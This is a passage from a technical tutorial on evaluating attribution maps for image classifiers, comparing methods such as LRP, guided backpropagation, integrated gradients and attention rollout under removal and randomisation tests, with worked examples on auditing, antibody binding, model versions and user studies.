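| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Contrastive LRP, opposite from other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
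| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

In this removal test, contrastive LRP beat ordinary LRP on both networks, but guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16 even though its output hardly changes with the label. Masking a prominent part of the main object can lower the true class's score even if the method would highlight the same part for every other class. The test is therefore a poor measure of label sensitivity.

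An earlier contrastive method changes only the first step of the backward pass. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) treats the $z^+$ rule's shares as probabilities in a random walk from the output to the input. The contrastive version subtracts the shares for "not elephant" from those for "elephant" at the last layer, then continues with the usual rule. The original map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra, and the contrastive map highlighted the elephant more clearly.

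The subtraction introduces negative values at the last layer, but the layers below still multiply by the same non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues expect that with more fully connected layers, the maps would again stop responding to the class. For both contrastive methods, a good label result shows only that the subtraction recovered a difference between classes, so a tester also needs to run the parameter randomisation test on the contrastive map to see how it responds to changes in the later layers' weights.

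Mixed LRP rules use the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the relevance vectors didn't converge in the fully connected layers, but they started to as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the network, the maps changed mainly in how strongly they highlighted each region. The details within a region seemed to stay the same.

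For example, suppose that a dog and a cat each occupy two pixels, and the lower layers have fixed the patterns within them at (3, 1) and (1, 2). The fully connected layers can still choose how much weight each animal gets. With weights of 2 and 1 for "dog", and 1 and 3 for "cat", the maps are:

| Label | Dog's pixels | Cat's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (6, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Cat | (3, 1) | (3, 6) |

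This method would pass a label test that checks which animal the map highlights, which is consistent with the good results of similar mixtures of rules in the grid pointing game. But the dog's first pixel always scores three times as high as its second, even if a change in the later layers makes the network rely on the second pixel instead. A similarity score for the whole map could miss this failure, because the balance between the animals would still change.

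The mixed rules worked less well on ResNet-50. Its final averaging layer passes the same relevance vector to every position, and the convolutional layers then mix positions across the whole image, so the maps still converged globally. A tester should report the label and model results separately for each architecture, and compare patterns within individual regions as well as the full maps.

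## Choosing a method when its test results conflict

Some modified backpropagation methods fail label and model tests because they produce nearly the same map whatever happens in the network's upper layers. Yet they can do very well in removal tests. Anyone with both results needs to know why they differ before deciding which to trust.

### Occlusion against randomisation

Binder and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP. They used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged the results over the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

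For the removal test, they replaced the 30 patches of each image that had the highest average attribution, one by one, with the same patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the model's output fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered images look less strange than images with random patches. The patches measured 8 by 8 or 15 by 15 pixels. Thirty of the larger ones cover about 13% of a 224 by 224 image, so the test checks only the top of each map's ranking.

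The randomisation test reset the layers to new starting values, beginning at the output, and computed the structural similarity (SSIM) between the old and new maps.

The removal and randomisation tests rank the methods in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the three gradient-based methods in the removal test, but did worse in the randomisation test because their maps changed less.

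One explanation is that these methods partly ignore the model and outline the main object, which often suffices for a good score in a removal test. Binder and colleagues think instead that the randomisation test rewards noisy maps and penalises maps that correctly reflect the parts of the network left unchanged. Most of them helped to create LRP, which gives them an interest in the answer but doesn't affect the validity of their theorems.

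They add that the randomisation test seems unrelated to any practical use, because nobody would deploy a randomised network, whereas a removal test examines the trained model people will use. This overlooks people who compare versions of a model and need to know whether a map will show that the weights have changed.

The right explanation probably differs between methods. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule also give nearly the same map for different classes when the network is intact, and noise in the other methods' maps can't explain that. LRP with the epsilon rule, without its stabiliser, equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so the two depend equally on the upper layers.

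The removal test can also underrate the gradient. Take a patch of four pixels with the values (4, 0, 4, 0) and the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, which gives 8. Blurring the patch evenly to (2, 2, 2, 2) lowers the output to 0. The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), which averages 0, so a tester who ranks patches by their average signed gradient would give this patch no importance. Gradient times input gives (4, 0, 4, 0), which averages 2. A tester who uses patches should therefore also rank them by the average absolute value of their pixels' scores.

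### Conflicts that disappear with another similarity score

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports removal and randomisation tests of several methods on a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Angelakis trained it on seven sets of medical images, with 50 training images per class and ten random seeds. The removal results below are averages over 1,200 maps per method. For the randomisation test, Angelakis replaced all the weights at once and compared 28 pairs of maps.

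| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Cosine after randomisation | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 1.000 | −0.130 | 14% |
| Attention rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.861 | 0.158 | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.628 | 0.086 | 23% |
| The network's built-in map | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.963 | −0.163 | 11% |
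| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.919 | 0.028 | 19% |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.999 | −0.076 | 10% |

A random map scored 0.376 on both removal tests, and two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches.

Gradient attention rollout, which combines attention with the gradient for the target class, did best in both removal tests. After randomisation, its rank correlation was slightly negative and its overlap was close to chance, so the order of the patches had changed almost entirely. Its cosine similarity was 1.000, which would look like a complete failure on its own.

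Two maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the features in opposite orders. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) do this, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, because every score is close to 1. Subtracting each map's average gives (−0.01, 0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0, −0.01), whose cosine similarity is −1. The network's built-in map is prone to the same problem. The network produces it by passing the evidence from 196 patches through a softmax, so every score is positive, and if the evidence is similar everywhere, every score is close to 1/196.

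The choice of score can nearly reverse the ranking of the methods. Measured by cosine similarity, integrated gradients is the most sensitive to the weights and gradient attention rollout the least. Measured by overlap, RISE is the most sensitive and attention rollout the least, with integrated gradients second from last. The two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.77. Angelakis writes that integrated gradients is the most sensitive method under all the measures, but the overlap and rank correlations don't support this.

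RISE did poorly on removal, so it is not an example of a method that does well on removal and badly on randomisation. Its deletion score was only slightly better than a random map's, and its correlation with the effect of occluding each patch was 0.011. Its low overlap after randomisation may also be misleading. Angelakis used 128 random masks per map. If two RISE maps of the same trained network made with different masks also overlap by about 10%, the low overlap comes from noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

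For plain attention rollout, part of the conflict remains. It had the second-best deletion score, but its overlap after randomisation stayed well above chance.

Another reason for caution is that some of the networks had learned little. On retinal scans, macro-F1, a measure of classification performance averaged across classes, was only 0.274 out of 1. Randomising such a network removes less learned information than randomising a good one.

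### A conflict that remains

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a conflict that remains when one changes the similarity score. It compares attribution methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The main tests use 565 ImageNet photographs.

On VGG-16, LRP with the epsilon rule did best in the removal test, but after complete randomisation the rank correlation of its maps still had a magnitude of 0.341, and their HOG similarity was 0.457. On ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta rule had corresponding values of 0.454 and 0.469. No other method kept a higher rank correlation. Yet the alpha-beta rule beat the plain gradient when the top 20% of the pixels were removed, with an area of 6.97 against 8.08, where lower is better. Since the pixel ranking and the outlines both survived randomisation, neither rank correlation nor HOG similarity resolves the conflict.

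The paper then compares the backward calculations instead of the finished maps. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the input and gives each path $\zeta$ through the network a probability. The Hellinger distance between the walks for networks $A$ and $B$ is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\, \Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The distance between the two networks' path probabilities is 0 if the probabilities match and 1 if the networks have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel through different hidden neurons. The trained network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the randomised one gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8}$, or about 0.45, but the attribution map is the same because both paths end at the same pixel.

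In the experiments, the distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed near its level for completely random networks. Across images, it barely correlated with map similarity (at most 0.19). So the backward calculation did depend on the weights, but this dependence was lost when the method added up the paths to make a map.

*Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that this locates the failure without removing it, because users see only the map. A large distance is also not evidence that two networks behave differently. Swapping the two hidden neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's output the same for every input, but it exchanges the path probabilities and again gives a distance of 0.45.

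### Telling a trade-off from a disagreement or a gap

In a real trade-off, changing the method improves one property and worsens another on the same network and images. *Playing the Network Backward* gives a good example. Its method has a temperature setting that controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the strongest connections. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of attribution inside the object's outline from 0.461 to 0.723. A version tuned for this purpose, which also changed other settings, had these results on the test images:

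| Version | Share inside the object | Removal area (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned version outlines objects better, but it is less stable and does worse in the removal test. It may still be good enough for a rough object outline, but it is unsuitable for finding shortcuts in the background, because the tuning moves attribution away from the background even if the network relies on it.

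For gradient attention rollout, cosine and overlap give conflicting results on the same pairs of maps, so the conflict is between metrics and doesn't require the user to accept a trade-off. A tester should choose the metric that matches how people will read the map. If they look only at the brightest regions, the overlap of the top 10% is more relevant than a cosine that depends mostly on average brightness. If they also interpret positive and negative scores differently, the metric has to take the signs into account.

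Often a method has no published result on a given test. Boggust and colleagues tabulated published results for 25 versions of attribution methods on 33 tests, but many of the 825 possible pairs have never been tested, because evaluation papers typically try only some of the existing methods. The gap is widest for label sensitivity, which has only two tests. Both of them, the data randomisation test and the model contrast score, also change the model's weights, so neither measures how a method responds when only the target label changes.

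Boggust and colleagues also warn that their verdicts of "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive" are partly subjective. If a study reports only that one method beat another, both may have passed or both may have failed. When a study included a random baseline, they judged the methods against it. A missing result is neither a pass nor a fail, and a method may have the most published passes only because researchers have tested it most.

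### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the conclusion that the map has to support, and whether the user will change the input, the target label or the weights to reach it.
2. Create two changes of that kind with known effects on the model, one that clearly alters its response and one that doesn't. Check both by running the model.
3. Compute the maps before and after each change. The map should show the first change and stay nearly the same under the second.
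4. Repeat the run with the same model, and include a control that ignores the model, such as an edge detector. This shows how much similarity or difference to expect without any useful information.
5. If similarity scores disagree, look for shared zeros, dropped signs, a large average score or noise, and then use the score that fits how people will read the map.
6. Reject any method that fails the required test. Use the other results, such as speed and stability, to choose among the rest.
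7. Before acting on a map, change the highlighted features and confirm that the model responds as the map suggests.

The order matters because, in an average over all the tests, good results that the user doesn't need could offset a disqualifying failure. If every method fails step 3, the user should test the model directly instead of picking the least bad map.

### Auditing reliance on a sensitive feature

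Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan model uses gender. The model's approval score is $3x - 2g$, where $x$ is income and $g$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. At an income of 1, men score 3 and women score 1.

Gradient times input gives (3, −2) for a woman but (3, 0) for a man. An auditor who looked only at men's maps would conclude that gender has no effect, although changing it would lower a man's score by 2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem. If the baseline is instead the same applicant with the other gender, integrated gradients attributes 2 to gender for the man and −2 for the woman, which correctly shows his advantage and her disadvantage.

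A method is unsuitable for this audit if it gives gender no importance when changing gender alters the score, or gives gender importance when the model ignores it. The auditor can check for the second error by running the method on a copy of the model trained without access to gender.

Insensitivity to the upper layers also rules a method out, even though the auditor is studying only one model. A hidden layer may detect a sensitive feature that the upper layers then cancel out. A map that stays the same whatever those layers do can't show whether the feature affects the decision. The auditor therefore has a reason to avoid guided backpropagation, despite its good occlusion results.

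A method that doesn't respond to the target label is acceptable if the model has only one output and the map passes the input checks. The auditor can also accept low agreement between separately trained networks, because the audit covers only one network and another may treat applicants differently.

To check a single known feature, the auditor should change it and rerun the model. An attribution map is more helpful for finding features that stand in for gender, such as an occupation held mostly by women. The auditor can then test those features directly.

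### Comparing classes for one input

Take the biologist who wants to know which parts of an antibody matter for binding to each of two targets. Suppose that altering region 1 lowers the predicted binding to target X by 2.0 and to target Y by 0.1, while altering region 2 lowers them by 0.4 and 1.8. Three methods give these maps:

| Method | Map for X | Map for Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
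| Second | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Third | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |

The first method fails because its map doesn't change with the label. The third method's map changes as much as the second's, but it swaps the two labels' regions. Only the second method agrees with the model, so a low similarity between the maps for two labels isn't enough to show that a method does.

A method is unsuitable if it produces identical maps for labels with different evidence, however well it does on removal tests. Attention rollout is excluded because it has no target label, and guided backpropagation and $z^+$-rule LRP are excluded on networks where their maps for different labels converge. Mixed LRP rules may be good enough for choosing between regions, but not for comparing details within a region.

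To learn why the antibody binds better to X than to Y, the biologist needs a contrastive map.

In this case, some similarity between the attributions before and after parameter randomisation is tolerable, because the biologist isn't changing the weights and the similarity may reflect a skip connection. A large difference between separately trained networks is also acceptable if the biologist wants to understand one model, but not if the aim is to learn about the antibody itself, because the highlighted regions may depend on the random seed.

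### Comparing versions of a model

For this task, the map has to change when the new version responds differently and stay the same when it doesn't. Angelakis provides reference points for both. To make the medical networks smaller and faster, Angelakis converted 210 of them to mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The predicted class stayed the same in 99.98% of 964,920 comparisons. The table compares the network's built-in map before and after this conversion, and before and after full randomisation:

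| Change | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to 8-bit arithmetic | 0.99996 | 0.994 | 97% |
| Randomising all the weights | 0.963 | −0.163 | 11% |

Both cosine similarities are high, but the overlap distinguishes a harmless change from a destructive one. A developer comparing two versions of this network could check where their overlap falls between 11% and 97%.

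Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than randomisation does, so a method that passes a randomisation test may still miss the effects of fine-tuning. The developer should also fine-tune a copy of the model to rely on a known feature, such as a watermark, and check that the method assigns that feature more importance than before. The five methods that Clark and colleagues tested on watermarks would probably have failed this check.

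A method is unsuitable for comparing two versions of a model if it produces the same map for both even though they respond differently to masking. This failure is especially likely when the developer has fine-tuned only the last layer and the method converges in the lower layers. A method is also unsuitable if its maps differ as much between two runs on one version as they do between versions.

The developer can, however, accept a method that handles small input changes badly, because both versions receive the same image. A mediocre removal score is also acceptable if the method reliably detects the kind of change that matters. The maps may then be useful for finding differences between the versions, even if they are poor at showing all the features that either version uses.

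### Whether passing a test predicts usefulness

These tests examine the map, but someone still has to notice what it shows and act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, examined both steps. They deliberately introduced faults into image classifiers, checked whether attribution maps revealed them, and asked 54 people to judge models with the help of such maps. They covered four kinds of fault:

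- a background that gives away the label in the training images
- wrong labels in the training data
- weights that someone has accidentally reset
- images unlike those the model was trained on

For the background fault, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the shortcut. Maps from 15 methods were then compared with two reference maps, one that gave all the importance to the background and one that weighted the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal.

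The second comparison gave SSIM scores between 0.78 and 0.98, which Adebayo and colleagues take as evidence that the maps revealed the fault. But its reference comes partly from the method under test, so a method that marks the background's texture regardless of what the network has learned could also score well. The first reference doesn't have this weakness. SmoothGrad-Squared scored only 0.063 against it and VarGrad only 0.075, although VarGrad had the highest score against the second reference.

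A stricter test would compare the maps with those of a network that hasn't learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues made that comparison in their later watermark experiment and found little difference. The two experiments used different features and networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the later result makes the optimistic one harder to rely on.

To test whether attribution maps reveal wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the training labels flipped. For each mislabelled image, they compared the maps from this network with the maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps were too similar to be much help in detecting a wrong label.

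The methods' poor results may be partly due to the network. It reached 93.2% accuracy on its training data. If it had learned none of the flipped labels, it could have reached at most 90%, so it must have learned at least about a third of them. It may have predicted the true class for the rest, and the maps for those images should then look normal.

Resetting the weights of VGG-16 from the output backwards left the maps from guided backpropagation and several other modified backpropagation methods nearly unchanged while only the higher layers were random. This agrees with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. For unfamiliar images, some maps looked much like those from a network trained on such images, so someone looking only at the map could miss the problem.

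In the user study, participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, along with the model's predictions and its maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. These are some of the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
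|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. For the model that had learned the background, most said the map didn't highlight the part they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some would have recommended the model anyway.

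With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the normal model and the one that had learned the background. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, it was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the other. All three methods respond to randomised weights when the tester keeps the signs, so the randomisation test would not have predicted this difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images. A map can therefore improve someone's understanding of a model without helping them make the decision they face.

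Sensitivity tests can rule out a method that cannot show a particular fault. To find out whether people will catch the fault, a developer has to test participants on models that have it and models that don't, and compare the decisions they make with and without the maps. The models' predictions should look equally good, because otherwise participants can reject the faulty model without using the map.
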